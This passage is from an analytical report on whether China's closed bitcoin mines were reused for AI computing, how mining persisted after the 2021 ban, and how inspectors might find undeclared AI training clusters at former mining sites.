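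Accounts of both places describe new construction. A Bloomberg reporter who visited Ulanqab in 2026 saw cranes, empty lots stacked with steel rods, and hundreds of workers leaving data-centre building sites, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. Inner Mongolia Daily's *算力项目建设加速推进* reported in October 2026 that builders at Horinger had just finished the main structure of a data centre for the software company 东方国信. The complex is to have 20,000 racks, but it will store and back up data for industrial companies, not train AI.

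Rack counts are generally a poor guide to AI computing capacity. Li and Yuan describe one Horinger centre that gets 20,000 petaflops from 672 racks, or about 30 petaflops per rack. A data centre that the power company Datang is building at Ulanqab will have 6,000 petaflops across 6,400 racks, or less than one per rack. An analyst who ranked the two by floor space or number of racks would wrongly conclude that the Datang centre had more computing capacity.

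Some of the power supply is new too. In July 2025 a data-centre base in Ulanqab's Chahar high-tech zone began drawing on its own wind and solar plant, according to *45MW/180MWh!全国首个数据中心源网荷储一体化绿电直供项目投运* (2025), a notice from the region's solar industry association (内蒙古太阳能行业协会). The plant has 200 MW of wind, 100 MW of solar and a battery that can supply 45 MW for four hours. The base is to have 12 computing halls and about 25,000 racks, at a cost of 9.1 billion yuan. Global Times reports that the company behind the dedicated-line 360 MW wind and solar project at Horinger has approval for further phases of 500 MW, due by the end of 2026.

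These plants do not make the data centres independent of coal. If the Ulanqab plant performs as well as the one at Horinger should, it will average about 67 MW over the year, and its battery will not last through a calm night. The base will then need power from the public grid, some of which may come from coal plants that once supplied miners. Every household and factory on the grid has the same connection to those plants, so it would not make sense to call this reuse.

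The former mines around Ordos, a coal city, are in the same region as the new computing clusters but more than 150 kilometres from Horinger and nearly 300 from Ulanqab. It is unclear what happened to the mines themselves. On the figures above, the parts of Inner Mongolia outside the two big computing cities had at most about 70,000 petaflops in May 2026. Running that would take 140 to 300 MW, depending on the chips, which is the power used by 8 to 18 average-sized projects of the 45 mining projects the region closed. Former mines could have supplied some of that power, though part of the 70,000 petaflops is probably Hohhot's own growth between February and May.

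A small project outside those cities, in Erenhot on the Mongolian border, is also new construction. Work began in July 2026 on a 2,250-petaflop centre attached to a renewable microgrid, a small local power network. Builders were fitting out the interior by 1 December and expected to finish that month, according to 正北方网's *算力上新！二连浩特拓远智算中心项目稳步推进* (2026). A developer who can build a hall in six months has little reason to look for an old mining shed unless it has a better grid connection.

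### Yiwu and the planned Nvidia clusters

The most detailed evidence on Xinjiang comes from a 2025 Bloomberg investigation. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and the documents contain no explanation of how the companies meant to get them.

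About 70% of the planned computing was to go into one government-backed compound near Yiwu, a desert town in the Hami area. That would be roughly 80,000 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 MW by Vertiv's estimate for H100 clusters. In one project, the energy company Nyocor planned to start with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to the AI firm Infinigence.

On average, the 39 projects would each have had about 3,000 chips and needed 5 to 7 MW. Many former mines in Xinjiang must have had connections of that size, so investors could have spread the projects across old mining sites. Most chose to share a new compound instead. Nyocor's first phase would have needed only 4 or 5 MW, and at that scale a ready-made connection seems to have mattered less than having fibre, cooling and other tenants nearby.

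Much less computing capacity than planned had arrived by early 2026. By the end of January, 17 companies had moved into the Yiwu zone, with 7,500 petaflops in use and another 14,500 being connected, according to 于, a reporter for Xinjiang Daily. Since an H100 has a peak speed of about one petaflop, the capacity in use was less than a tenth of what the planned 80,000 chips would have provided. American officials had doubted from the start that China could obtain so many restricted chips, RCR Wireless reported, and Nvidia had warned that smuggled ones were a poor basis for a data centre. Some of the chips in the zone may also be Chinese. Companies in the north-west now use Chinese chips on a large scale, according to Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

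The zone has a planned area of 1,400 mu, or about 93 hectares, and its main building is a purpose-built computing centre of 35,000 square metres. Neither 于 nor Xinhua mentions a former mine there. Xinhua does report difficulties that a remote mining site would share. Local officials have trouble finding qualified staff, and one described the machines as "waiting for" people. Data also takes about 50 milliseconds to travel between Hami and Chongqing, though this delay does not hinder training.

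Bloomberg's reporters were able to obtain documents in which companies had named restricted American chips. Converting a closed mine is less sensitive than buying smuggled chips, so an approval or tender for such a project would probably give the address openly. Identifying the conversions would still require comparing those addresses with a list of former mines. Bloomberg reported no converted mines, but its reporters were looking for Nvidia chips, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

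### Zhundong and the rest of Xinjiang

The Zhundong park is the best place in Xinjiang to test for reuse because it was a well-known bitcoin-mining centre and officials named it when they shut down the mining. *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (The Block, 2021) reports that the government of Changji prefecture told Zhundong officials to stop all bitcoin mining by 2 p.m. on 9 June 2021. The park has coal mines and coal-fired power stations, so it is among the most suitable sites for conversion.

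CoinDesk's *Some Xinjiang Bitcoin Miners Instructed to Shut Down* (2021) gives the area of the Zhundong industrial park as 15,500 square kilometres, about half the size of Belgium. An AI centre there could be 100 kilometres from the nearest former mine and still be in the same park. A shared address would be much stronger evidence of reuse at Yiwu, where the whole zone covers less than one square kilometre.

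The evidence does not meet even that weak standard. 热米娜 reports that Changji was one of Xinjiang's four computing clusters by the end of June 2026, but does not say where its data centres are, and the prefecture extends far beyond the park. The only data centre that 于 describes in Zhundong belongs to a coal company, which spent 330 million yuan on 65 digital systems, including a "cloud computing data centre", to run its mine remotely. A keyword search for data centres in former bitcoin-mining parks would find this one, although it has nothing to do with AI training or bitcoin.

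The table compares Zhundong with the main computing sites that 于 describes.

| Site | Computing in use | Planned | Relation to mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karamay cloud-computing park | More than 20,000 petaflops, end of 2025 | No figure | Government approval in 2012; no known mine |
| Tuoli computing park | 12,500 petaflops, early 2026 | 75,000 registered, 30,000 expected by the end of 2026 | Developed within the previous two years; no known mine |
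| Yiwu computing zone | 7,500 petaflops, January 2026 | More than 60,000 | New main building; no known mine |
| Zhundong industrial park | None reported, apart from the coal company's systems | No figure | Major mining centre until June 2021 |

Reuse is hardest to rule out in Karamay. The park is older than the ban, and miners elsewhere in China often rented space in data centres. If some did so in Karamay, AI servers could later have replaced the mining machines in the same racks without any construction or change of address. This is only a possibility, and satellite images or a planning file would probably not reveal it.

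The three computing sites had 40,000 petaflops in use by early 2026, but 热米娜 gives just under 30,000 for all of Xinjiang at the end of June. The lower total may omit Tuoli, which is outside the four official clusters. Running 30,000 to 40,000 petaflops would take about 60 to 170 MW, including cooling. The lower figure is for Nvidia H100s and the higher is for Huawei's latest cabinets.

Xinjiang's miners had drawn up to 3.5 gigawatts (GW) in their busiest months. Even if every declared AI chip in the region were in a former bitcoin mine, the chips would use no more than about 5% of the capacity the miners left. AI has therefore not taken over most of Xinjiang's mining sites, at least not openly. This evidence is stronger than the press reports because it does not depend on finding the sites.

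### Chongqing's computing base in Xinjiang

In its June 2026 plan, Chongqing's government describes the clusters of its proposed computing base in Xinjiang as "token factories". The term means plants that sell AI output by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. Two separate fibre routes would link Chongqing and Xinjiang, so that a single break could not cut the connection.

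The plan does not specify where in Xinjiang the base will be. Its targets do not help to locate the base, because they refer to computing capacity that Chongqing can assign to users, wherever the machines are. The city had 30,000 petaflops of such capacity in 2025 and wants 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. Chongqing's own data centres and rented capacity in other provinces could meet much of that.

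The city also lowered its ambitions slightly between the draft and the final version. The draft, 重庆市大数据发展局's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set a target of 110,000 petaflops in 2027 and promised to complete the Xinjiang project by then. The final version says only that the project will continue. An analyst should therefore treat the base as a policy backed by money and fibre, but one whose location is unknown. The policy links Chongqing to the same province as the miners, and it would take a tender or an energy permit to locate the base more precisely.

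Chongqing also imports electricity from Xinjiang, partly over a high-voltage line from Hami. Power stations near that line can sell to a large city without relying on nearby computing, so they have less need to find a tenant for an old mining hall.

### Sichuan and Yunnan

Sichuan's newer computing projects are mostly outside the prefectures where the 26 listed mines stood. An article printed beside 廉's describes several in Meishan, a city next to Chengdu, all in new buildings. They include a telecoms centre with room for 200 racks that opened in January 2026 and a bank's data centre that was due to open that October.

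Meishan's AI centre has a capacity of 232 petaflops and would need about 1 MW at most, only slightly more than one small hydropower station in Yunnan supplied to miners. It could have fitted in a shed beside a dam, but its owner, a satellite company that analyses images of farmland, put it where its customers and engineers were.

The AI site at the Lianghekou dam in Ganzi comes closer to a mining location, but it shares only its prefecture and its use of hydropower with some of the closed mines. Its builders reused the dam's old construction tunnels, not a bitcoin mine. They also did not take over the miners' electricity, since Lianghekou's first turbines started in September 2021, three months after the province cut off its miners.

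Dam operators are interested in computing. *计及多元绿电消费与时空灵活性的算电协同优化* (2026), a study of how to match data centres' work to the supply of power, has a lead author employed by Yalong River Hydropower, the company that runs Lianghekou. The study is an optimisation exercise and does not show that the company has put computers at any other dam. There is no comparable lead for or against reuse in Aba or Ya'an, and an analyst should regard both as unexamined.

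Yunnan is in the same position. Its order of June 2021 was narrower than many headlines suggested, and Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*, added "sort of" to his own headline. The energy bureau was mainly concerned with hydropower stations that supplied miners illegally, so some mines with lawful connections may have stayed open for a while, leaving no power to reuse. Most of the named stations were too small for a useful training cluster, and aluminium smelters wanted the province's larger supplies. These reasons to expect little reuse in Yunnan are inferences, and a single tender for a computing centre at one of the 246 stations would outweigh them.

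### How much the missing examples prove

In the United States, conversions are easy to find because the owners announce them. Bitfarms, a publicly listed mining company, said in November 2025 that it would wind down mining over two years and convert a site in Washington State to AI or similar computing, according to Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025). The site was less than 1% of what the company could develop, but Bitfarms had good reason to announce the conversion because investors were interested in AI.

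A Chinese owner, by contrast, might not disclose that a site had been a mine. Many mines had used cover names, and after 2021 few people wanted to admit that they had owned one. A buyer could truthfully describe the property as an industrial building with a substation. But local officials like to advertise new computing projects, and state newspapers covered even the 2,250-petaflop hall in Erenhot. A mayor who had turned a banned mine into an AI centre would have had reason to publicize it.

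A little arithmetic shows how far the absence of examples can take an analyst. Suppose that each conversion has a chance *p* of leaving a public trace that somebody notices, and that the cases are independent. The chance of noticing none among *n* conversions is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each conversion had a 5% chance of being noticed, there would be a 60% chance that ten conversions would all go unnoticed, and an 8% chance that fifty would. If the chance of being noticed were 20%, ten would all go unnoticed 11% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is probably low at present, because press reports are a poor substitute for company filings and tenders, and few reporters have had a list of old mines. The absence of known examples is therefore decent evidence against fifty conversions but very little evidence against five.

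A systematic search would raise *p* and make a negative result more informative. It would help less in finding undeclared clusters, whose owners could avoid tenders, use shell companies or describe the work as something else. For those clusters, *p* might stay close to zero however carefully anyone read the documents.

The electricity argument has the same limit. Declared AI in Xinjiang uses far too little power to have taken up the capacity the miners left, but that total omits any undeclared cluster. A 20 MW cluster, enough for about 8,000 H100s, would have needed less than 1% of the power miners there used at their peak.

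### Miners in empty data centres

Officials were worried about miners inside data centres soon after the ban. In 2022 Shanghai's industry and planning commissions told the city's data-centre operators to check whether they or their customers were mining, and to sign a pledge by 25 June not to take part. Operators who broke it faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record. Shanghai had never been a major mining centre, so the authorities evidently thought miners could set up in rented racks almost anywhere.

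By 2025 this seems to have happened on a larger scale in the west. Reuters reported in November 2025 that miners were using cheap electricity and surplus data-centre capacity in energy-rich provinces such as Xinjiang, where investors had built more than customers needed, according to Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025). China had regained about 14% of the world's mining. Reuters relied on miners and people in the industry, whose statements are weaker evidence than a lease or a power bill for a particular building.

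The account makes economic sense, though. The surplus must be space and power, because AI chips can't compete with specialised machines at mining bitcoin. A miner needs only a rack, a strong electrical supply and a modest internet connection, and can move in within days. The owner of a half-empty hall has already paid for the building and its transformers, so almost any rent above the cost of the electricity is welcome. The government's minimum rates of use for data centres in the national hubs may give owners another reason to accept miners, if officials judge use by the number of full racks or the power they draw.

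Converting a mine for AI costs far more than installing mining machines, which probably explains why bitcoin miners move into data centres more readily than AI companies move into mines. The difference in cost also suggests that old mines back in use are most likely mining bitcoin. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that several people in the mining-machine trade described brokers shipping large batches of machines to mines in Xinjiang during 2025. The newsletter could not confirm the locations, and the rumours it mentions of police raids there rest on anonymous posts. Even so, a former mine already has the fans, wiring and grid connection that new mining machines need, so if one in Xinjiang starts drawing several megawatts again, bitcoin is a much more likely explanation than an AI cluster.

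## What continued mining shows about finding hidden computing

In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining and told power companies to cut miners off. By October 2025 its bitcoin miners were probably drawing 3 to 4 gigawatts (GW), at least half of what they had used before the ban. This is the nearest thing to a real test of whether a large amount of computing can continue after a government forbids it. The test is imperfect because some local officials probably knew about the mines and left them alone, and because outsiders know about the mining only through signals that an AI cluster would not give off.

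### The reported zero

The ban certainly switched off a lot of machines. The network's total hashrate, which miners cannot fake, fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It is much harder to say where the remaining machines were. Cambridge's map showed no mining at all in China in July and August. In September it showed 30.5 EH/s there, or 22.3% of the world total, and in January 2022 it showed 21.1%. (Morris (2022), in *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China*, dates the last figure to December 2021, but Cambridge prints it beside an American share that it gives for January.)

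Many people took the zero literally. In October 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China. George and colleagues still describe a complete collapse followed by a partial rebound. Cambridge did not publish the September figure until May 2022, so for seven months its public map showed no Chinese mining.

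The Cambridge team doubts that mining in China really fell to zero. Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining within a month. The team thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners kept working through the summer behind foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be abroad, and then switched to proxies inside China as the shock of the ban wore off and they grew more confident.

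Cambridge's figures support this explanation. They imply a network of about 120.7 EH/s in August, all of it supposedly outside China, and 136.7 EH/s in September, with 106.2 EH/s outside China. At least 14.5 EH/s, or 12% of the August network, had probably been in China all along, because otherwise hashrate in the rest of the world would have fallen by that amount in a month when miners were installing machines in the United States and Kazakhstan. The other 16 EH/s that appeared to return to China in September could be machines that restarted that month, or more hidden mining that growth abroad obscured.

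### How pools locate miners

Each participating pool located its customers by their internet addresses, added up their hashrate by country and sent Cambridge only the totals, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. Cambridge combined the totals and assumed that the rest of the network had the same geographic distribution. The sample covered 32% to 38% of the network, and most of the pools had once been headquartered in China. ViaBTC, one of the pools, stopped reporting after November 2021. The 21.1% for January 2022 is therefore based on three pools with a third of the world's hashrate, and might have differed by a few percentage points with another pool in the sample.

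Proxies cause errors within countries as well as between them. One pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang, a coastal province, so Cambridge divided that hashrate among the other Chinese provinces in proportion to their shares. The January 2022 map showed 5% of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland combined, although Cambridge knew of no significant mines in either. Some of that mining may have been in China, but miners in other countries use proxies too.

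George and colleagues and the Cambridge team both count on the cost of a slower connection to deter miners from disguising their location, but that cost is small. Bitcoin adds a block about every 600 seconds, and a miner whose connection is *d* seconds slower spends roughly that much longer on an outdated puzzle after each block. The share of revenue lost is therefore about

*d* ÷ 600.

A detour that adds a fifth of a second costs a miner 0.03% of earnings. The Heishui mine, with estimated earnings of more than 90 million yuan in a wet season, would have lost about 30,000 yuan. An unreliable proxy would cost more, but hardly enough to deter an owner who would otherwise have to close. The argument works reasonably well for the period before the ban, when few miners needed to hide, but has little force afterwards. George and colleagues use the provincial data only for the earlier period, and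 Cambridge also makes an exception for sudden shocks such as the ban.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Cambridge's map stops at January 2022, and *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes the project as discontinued. More recent figures come from Luxor, a mining-services company that publishes its data as Hashrate Index. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Luxor combines data from mining pools with data on trade in mining machines and the adoption of firmware, the software built into the machines.

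A proxy can't disguise a shipment of machines, so this method should be harder to fool than Cambridge's. But buyers can resell or move the machines. The company also seems to round its Chinese figures to the nearest 5 EH/s, so a change of that size from one quarter to the next means very little.

The table's 2021 and 2022 rows come from Cambridge. The figures for the two 2025 quarters come from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and a later edition. The 2026 figures come from Philpot (2026), in the same series, and the next two quarterly editions.

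| Period | China's share of world hashrate | Hashrate in China | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported | Unknown |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s | 2 GW |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 39.6 EH/s | 2 GW |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.8% | 125 EH/s | 2.5 to 3.8 GW |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | 2.9 to 4.4 GW |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | 2.5 to 3.8 GW |
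| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | 2.4 to 3.6 GW |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | 2.3 to 3.5 GW |

For the first two power figures, China's share is multiplied by the network's average load in 2021, about 10 GW on Cambridge's revised estimate. The later ones use the efficiency of mining machines, measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), or the energy needed for a trillion guesses. One EH/s at 1 J/TH takes exactly 1 megawatt (MW), so

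power in MW = hashrate in EH/s × efficiency in J/TH.

At 20 to 30 J/TH, 145 EH/s takes 2,900 to 4,350 MW. This assumes that Luxor's hashrate is right and that Chinese miners mostly have machines a few years old. Fans, pumps and transformer losses would add to the total.

The upper end is probably too high for 2026. Early that year, miners earned as little as $27.89 a day for each petahash per second (a thousandth of an EH/s), according to Philpot. Machines rated at 30 J/TH use 720 kilowatt-hours a day to supply one petahash per second, so at that rate they break even when power costs 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial users in Xinjiang pay roughly 4 to 6 cents, so owners of such old machines would have had to get a private discount from a power station or switch off.

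The data firm CryptoQuant gave a higher estimate, putting China's share at 15% to 20% in late 2025. On Luxor's total for the network, that is 154 to 206 EH/s, or 3.1 to 6.2 GW at the same efficiencies. At the top of that range, Chinese miners would have been using as much power as before the ban. Reuters also pointed to sales in China by Canaan, a manufacturer of mining machines, as a sign of the industry's return. Such sales are useful evidence because export records don't include machines that stay in China. Komaromi and colleagues rely on those records to track mining, since all the major manufacturers are in China. But a sale inside China does not prove that the buyer runs the machine there.

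China's share of hashrate has fallen since 2022 because mining elsewhere grew faster, and perhaps partly because Luxor and Cambridge measure it differently. The fall does not mean the ban slowly took effect, since Chinese miners had more hashrate in October 2025 than the whole world had in August 2021.

Philpot attributes China's lower hashrate in mid-2026 to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. That fits the drop from a year earlier, when China had 125 EH/s of a smaller world total. But in the first half of 2026 China's hashrate fell by 8% while the whole network's fell by 12%, which doesn't fit that explanation. Bitcoin's low price is enough to explain the decline in those months. The network was back above 1,000 EH/s by November 2026, according to *Hashrate Index Roundup (November 9, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026). If China's share was still about 12%, its miners were back to roughly 120 EH/s.

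### Two shutdowns in Xinjiang

The week of power cuts and safety inspections after the Xinjiang coal-mine flood of April 2021 showed early on how visible mining can be. The world's average hashrate fell by 46% on the first day, according to Forkast's *China’s crypto miners make hard choices to meet climate goals*. *China’s pledge to crack down on mining* (Tully, 2021) puts the loss at a third of the world's capacity, while ABMedia's figures imply 24%.

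These estimates differ partly because nobody measures total hashrate directly. Analysts infer it from how quickly new blocks appear, which varies by chance. The network normally finds about 144 blocks a day, with a typical random variation of 12, or 8%. A 46% fall is far too large to be chance, but the true fall could easily have been eight points larger or smaller.

The lowest of the three estimates best fits Cambridge's map. Xinjiang had 55.1% of Chinese mining at the start of the 2020 wet season, and China had 46% of the world's mining in April 2021, which would give Xinjiang about 25% of the world's total. A 46% loss would have required every miner in China to stop. Cambridge may have undercounted Xinjiang, since the outage lowered China's average for April, but the blackout did not reach every mine there. Bitdeer, a company that rents out mining power, told Forkast that its Xinjiang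 machines were outside the inspected area and kept running.

The chief executive of BTC.top, a mining pool operator, told Forkast that its output fell from 25 bitcoins a day to about 9.4 and that it lost about $5.9 million during the blackout. The figures are consistent with each other. Losing 15.6 bitcoins a day for a week comes to 109 bitcoins, and a $5.9 million loss would value them at about $54,000 each, close to the market price at the time.

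So a power cut in one remote region showed up within a day in a publicly available figure. Analysts could interpret the fall because they knew about the flood, but a similar one in December 2025 was much harder to interpret.

On 15 December Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, said the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and miners in China had shut down at least 400,000 machines. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, found several people in the industry who supported the claim, one of whom said anonymously that the central government had begun a long inspection. Harper estimated the lost load at 1.3 to 1.63 GW.

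Harper's numbers are inconsistent. Getting 100 EH/s from 1.3 GW would require machines rated at 13 J/TH, which is more efficient than the 14 to 17 J/TH that Philpot gives for modern ones. The estimate assumes that the typical machine is an Antminer S19, an older model rated at about 95 TH/s and 3.25 kW. About 400,000 of those would draw 1.3 GW but produce only 38 EH/s. Either the miners lost much less hashrate than Kong said, or they had newer machines.

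TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against the hashrate that individual pools reported. Foundry and Luxor, which mainly serve North America, had the steepest falls, together losing about 200 EH/s. A cold snap had pushed up American power prices that weekend, and miners there had cut back. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, but they have customers worldwide, including in the United States. By 17 December the combined total was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. SpiderPool was still down by roughly that amount the next day, while the other large pools had more or less recovered.

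The best estimate seems to be a lasting loss of about 20 EH/s, or 0.4 to 0.6 GW. Luxor's figure for China also fell by 20 EH/s between October and the first quarter of 2026, but this may not be independent confirmation, since Luxor uses pool data too. Philpot also repeats the figure of 400,000 machines, but if that many machines accounted for 20 EH/s, each would run at only 50 terahashes per second, about half the speed of an S19. TheEnergyMag suggests that some miners may have switched off for a day or two while inspectors were nearby and then started again. The pool data can't distinguish them from American miners who shut down until the weather warmed.

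Even with this data, outsiders could not tell which mines had closed. Luxor's public figures have no regional breakdown within China, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*, and Cambridge's provincial figures end in June 2021. The evidence for Xinjiang comes from people who sell and ship machines. Analysts therefore know roughly how much hidden mining there is but very little about where it is.

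### How officials look for mines

The published methods start with electricity. Morris reports that in 2021 the government said it would check schools, hospitals and other public institutions that receive subsidised power, and would charge them higher prices if they were mining. These checks might find a few racks in a university basement, but they would not find a mine at a private power station, where the generator's owner is selling the power and has no reason to complain.

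Off-grid power avoids the usual checks more completely, because the grid company has no meter at the site. Cambridge lists it as one of the two main ways miners hid, along with spreading out over many small sites. Small dams in Sichuan may have supplied some of these miners, one possible reason the province's recorded electricity use did not fall. If every hidden mine drew 1 MW, the October 2025 load would have required 2,900 to 4,400 sites, and a provincial energy bureau would have had trouble visiting them all.

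Internet traffic can also reveal mines. Miners exchange messages with their pools in a recognisable format, which software can pick out from other traffic. Komaromi and colleagues note that the method works only at particular points on the network and that miners can disguise their messages. Foreign researchers have access to few such points, but a state telecoms company carries the traffic of whole provinces. The central bank's 2021 notice called for monitoring technology of this general kind. A mine that connects through an encrypted proxy would be harder to recognise, though constant encrypted traffic from a remote site might still attract attention.

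Harper and TheEnergyMag attribute the December 2025 inspections to miners advertising their sites on social media, rather than to detective work of this sort. Harper names TikTok and the Chinese app Rednote. TheEnergyMag writes that officials had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet. Harper goes further, describing a system of favouritism for people close to the Communist Party, but gives no examples, so this claim is much weaker.

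The size of the load makes at least the milder version believable. The 20 EH/s that stayed offline would have used as much power as a large generating unit at a coal plant. Somebody had to generate and bill for that electricity, and it is hard to see how power stations and local grid companies could have overlooked it. They also had a reason to say nothing, because miners were customers who paid every month. Owners of half-empty data centres who rented space to miners had the same reason.

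Enforcement may have hit other cryptocurrencies harder than bitcoin. TheEnergyMag reports that the hashrate of Litecoin, a smaller coin, fell by about a fifth during the December shutdowns and had barely recovered by December 18. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the unconfirmed reports of police raids in Xinjiang go back to June 2025.

No published count compares the mines that officials found with the ones they missed, so the ban can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Continued mining does show that several gigawatts of forbidden computing can run for years in a country whose government controls the grid, when the people who could report it would rather not. This is better evidence about those people's incentives than about how hard it is to find a large electrical load.

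### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bitcoin miner can't work without an outside connection. It needs every new block within seconds and has to send its results out, nearly always through a pool that knows its internet address. Its work then adds to a public total. The owner of a training cluster can avoid all of this by bringing in the data on disks, training a model for months with no outside connection, and carrying the finished model away on a drive.

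There is also no public total for AI computing, so if a province cut power to a dozen undeclared clusters, no worldwide figure would fall. Analysts could tell that the zero reported for July 2021 was wrong because they could compare it with the bitcoin network's total. An inspector who found three undeclared clusters could not check in the same way whether there were more. Records of chip production and sales could supply a rough total, but only if they covered chips made and sold inside China, which present the same problem as mining machines that never cross a border.

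Large training clusters, however, are physically easier to find than mines. Miners can divide their machines among hundreds of sheds, each with a fan, a transformer and a modest internet connection, and the only drawback is inconvenience. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips on one fast network, with tens of megawatts and heavy cooling in one place. An inspector who finds a 20 MW cluster has found all of it, whereas finding one of twenty 1 MW mines uncovers only a twentieth of the same load. A cluster is also too expensive to abandon and too heavy to move quickly, so analysts using satellite images have more signs to look for and more time to find them.

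A mine earns money only while it is running, so its owner has to avoid detection indefinitely, whereas a training project needs to stay hidden only until the model is finished, perhaps a few months after the chips are installed. An inspection system that took as long as Cambridge did to correct its figure of zero for Chinese mining could miss the whole training run.

The biggest difference between hidden mining and hidden AI training may lie in whom the operator is hiding from. Miners hid from the central government, sometimes with local help. A company that trained models on smuggled chips might be in a similar position, with a local government that valued the investment and did not ask where the chips came from. The mining record is a fairly good guide to that case, and it suggests that Beijing's orders alone can't be relied on. A secret state project would be hidden from foreigners instead,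 and the people who ignored miners would be under instructions to ignore it. The grid company could leave the site out of its published statistics, the telecoms company could ignore its traffic, and police could keep visitors away.

A state project would also be easier to keep secret. Bitcoin mining involved thousands of owners, brokers and workers, some of whom showed off their machines online. A government could limit knowledge of one or two clusters to a much smaller group and punish anyone who talked. The failure to stop mining is therefore poor evidence that such a project would leak. It is also poor evidence that foreign inspectors with access to power bills could not find the project, because Chinese officials often had those bills but lacked a reason to act on them. Foreign inspectors would have a reason, but they would need an agreement to see the bills.

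## Searching former mining sites for undeclared clusters

Satellite images would probably reveal an AI cluster of 10 megawatts (MW) or more at a former bitcoin mine if nobody had tried to hide it. They are of little use for smaller sites, and they can't show whether an operating hall contains AI chips or mining machines. Telling the two apart requires purchase records, witnesses or a visit, most of which depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. Counting AI chips could put an upper limit on estimates of hidden computing, but it would seldom identify a particular mine.

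### From a list of mines to a few suspects

Official counts give a starting list of 317 sites: 26 projects in Sichuan, 246 hydropower stations in Yunnan and 45 projects in Inner Mongolia. The list has large gaps. Sichuan may have had about 80 big farms, and Xinjiang does not seem to have published a comparable count. An analyst could fill some of the gaps with company registers, old articles from the mining press and satellite images taken before June 2021, while the farms were still running.

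The next step is to remove sites that miners dismantled or that could never support a useful cluster. Yunnan's stations supplied a little under 1 MW each on average, so dropping them cuts the list from 317 sites to 71. Whether it is safe to drop them depends on the size of training run that the analyst is worried about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of the proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

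An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed, a common assumption, does about 5 × 10^21 calculations in five months, roughly the length of Yunnan's wet season. Completing a training run of 10^27 calculations in that time would take about 190,000 chips, far more than any single former mine could power. A run of 10^24 would take only about 190, and a 1 MW station could power twice that many. An analyst looking for a rival to the leading models can therefore ignore the small dams, but an inspector enforcing the strictest of these proposals would have to check them.

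The analyst then looks for changes since the miners left. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. It uses images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to see when builders cleared land and put up walls. These images are free but coarse, with pixels about 10 metres across, so a hall of 2,000 square metres covers only about 20 of them. That is enough to show a new building, and the analyst can then buy sharper images of the few sites that have changed.

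Anyone searching the former mining sites has to compare those that look active with the data centres China has already declared. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large data centres, 60 centres built for AI and 14 national supercomputing centres for 2023. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the intelligence company Strider, puts the number of AI data centres at more than 250 by 2025, though some of the increase may come from a broader definition. The full report, which Strider produced with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, includes a map.

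A site's absence from such lists is only weak evidence that it houses an undeclared cluster. The state's tracking platform omits about a third of China's declared computing. If an ordinary data centre has a one-in-three chance of being missing and an undeclared cluster is certain to be missing, the undeclared cluster is only three times as likely to be missing as the ordinary data centre.

Looking for evidence from power, purchases and people takes much more work per site, so it is worth doing only after these steps. The table shows how much of the search an outsider can do alone.

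| Step | Foreign observer alone | With Chinese cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| List the mines | Closure notices, company registers, press reports | Energy bureaus' complete lists |
| Remove unsuitable sites | Dated satellite images | Records of each grid connection |
| Look for building work and cooling plant | Satellite images, including thermal ones | Aircraft, drones and visits |
| Compare with declared data centres | Public directories and maps | The state platform's own data |
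| Check power use | Heat, as a rough substitute | Meter readings |
| Check purchases | Published tenders, foreign exporters' records | Chinese chip makers' sales records |
| Ask people | Intelligence work and unsolicited tips | Interviews and protected whistleblowing |

### What satellites can find

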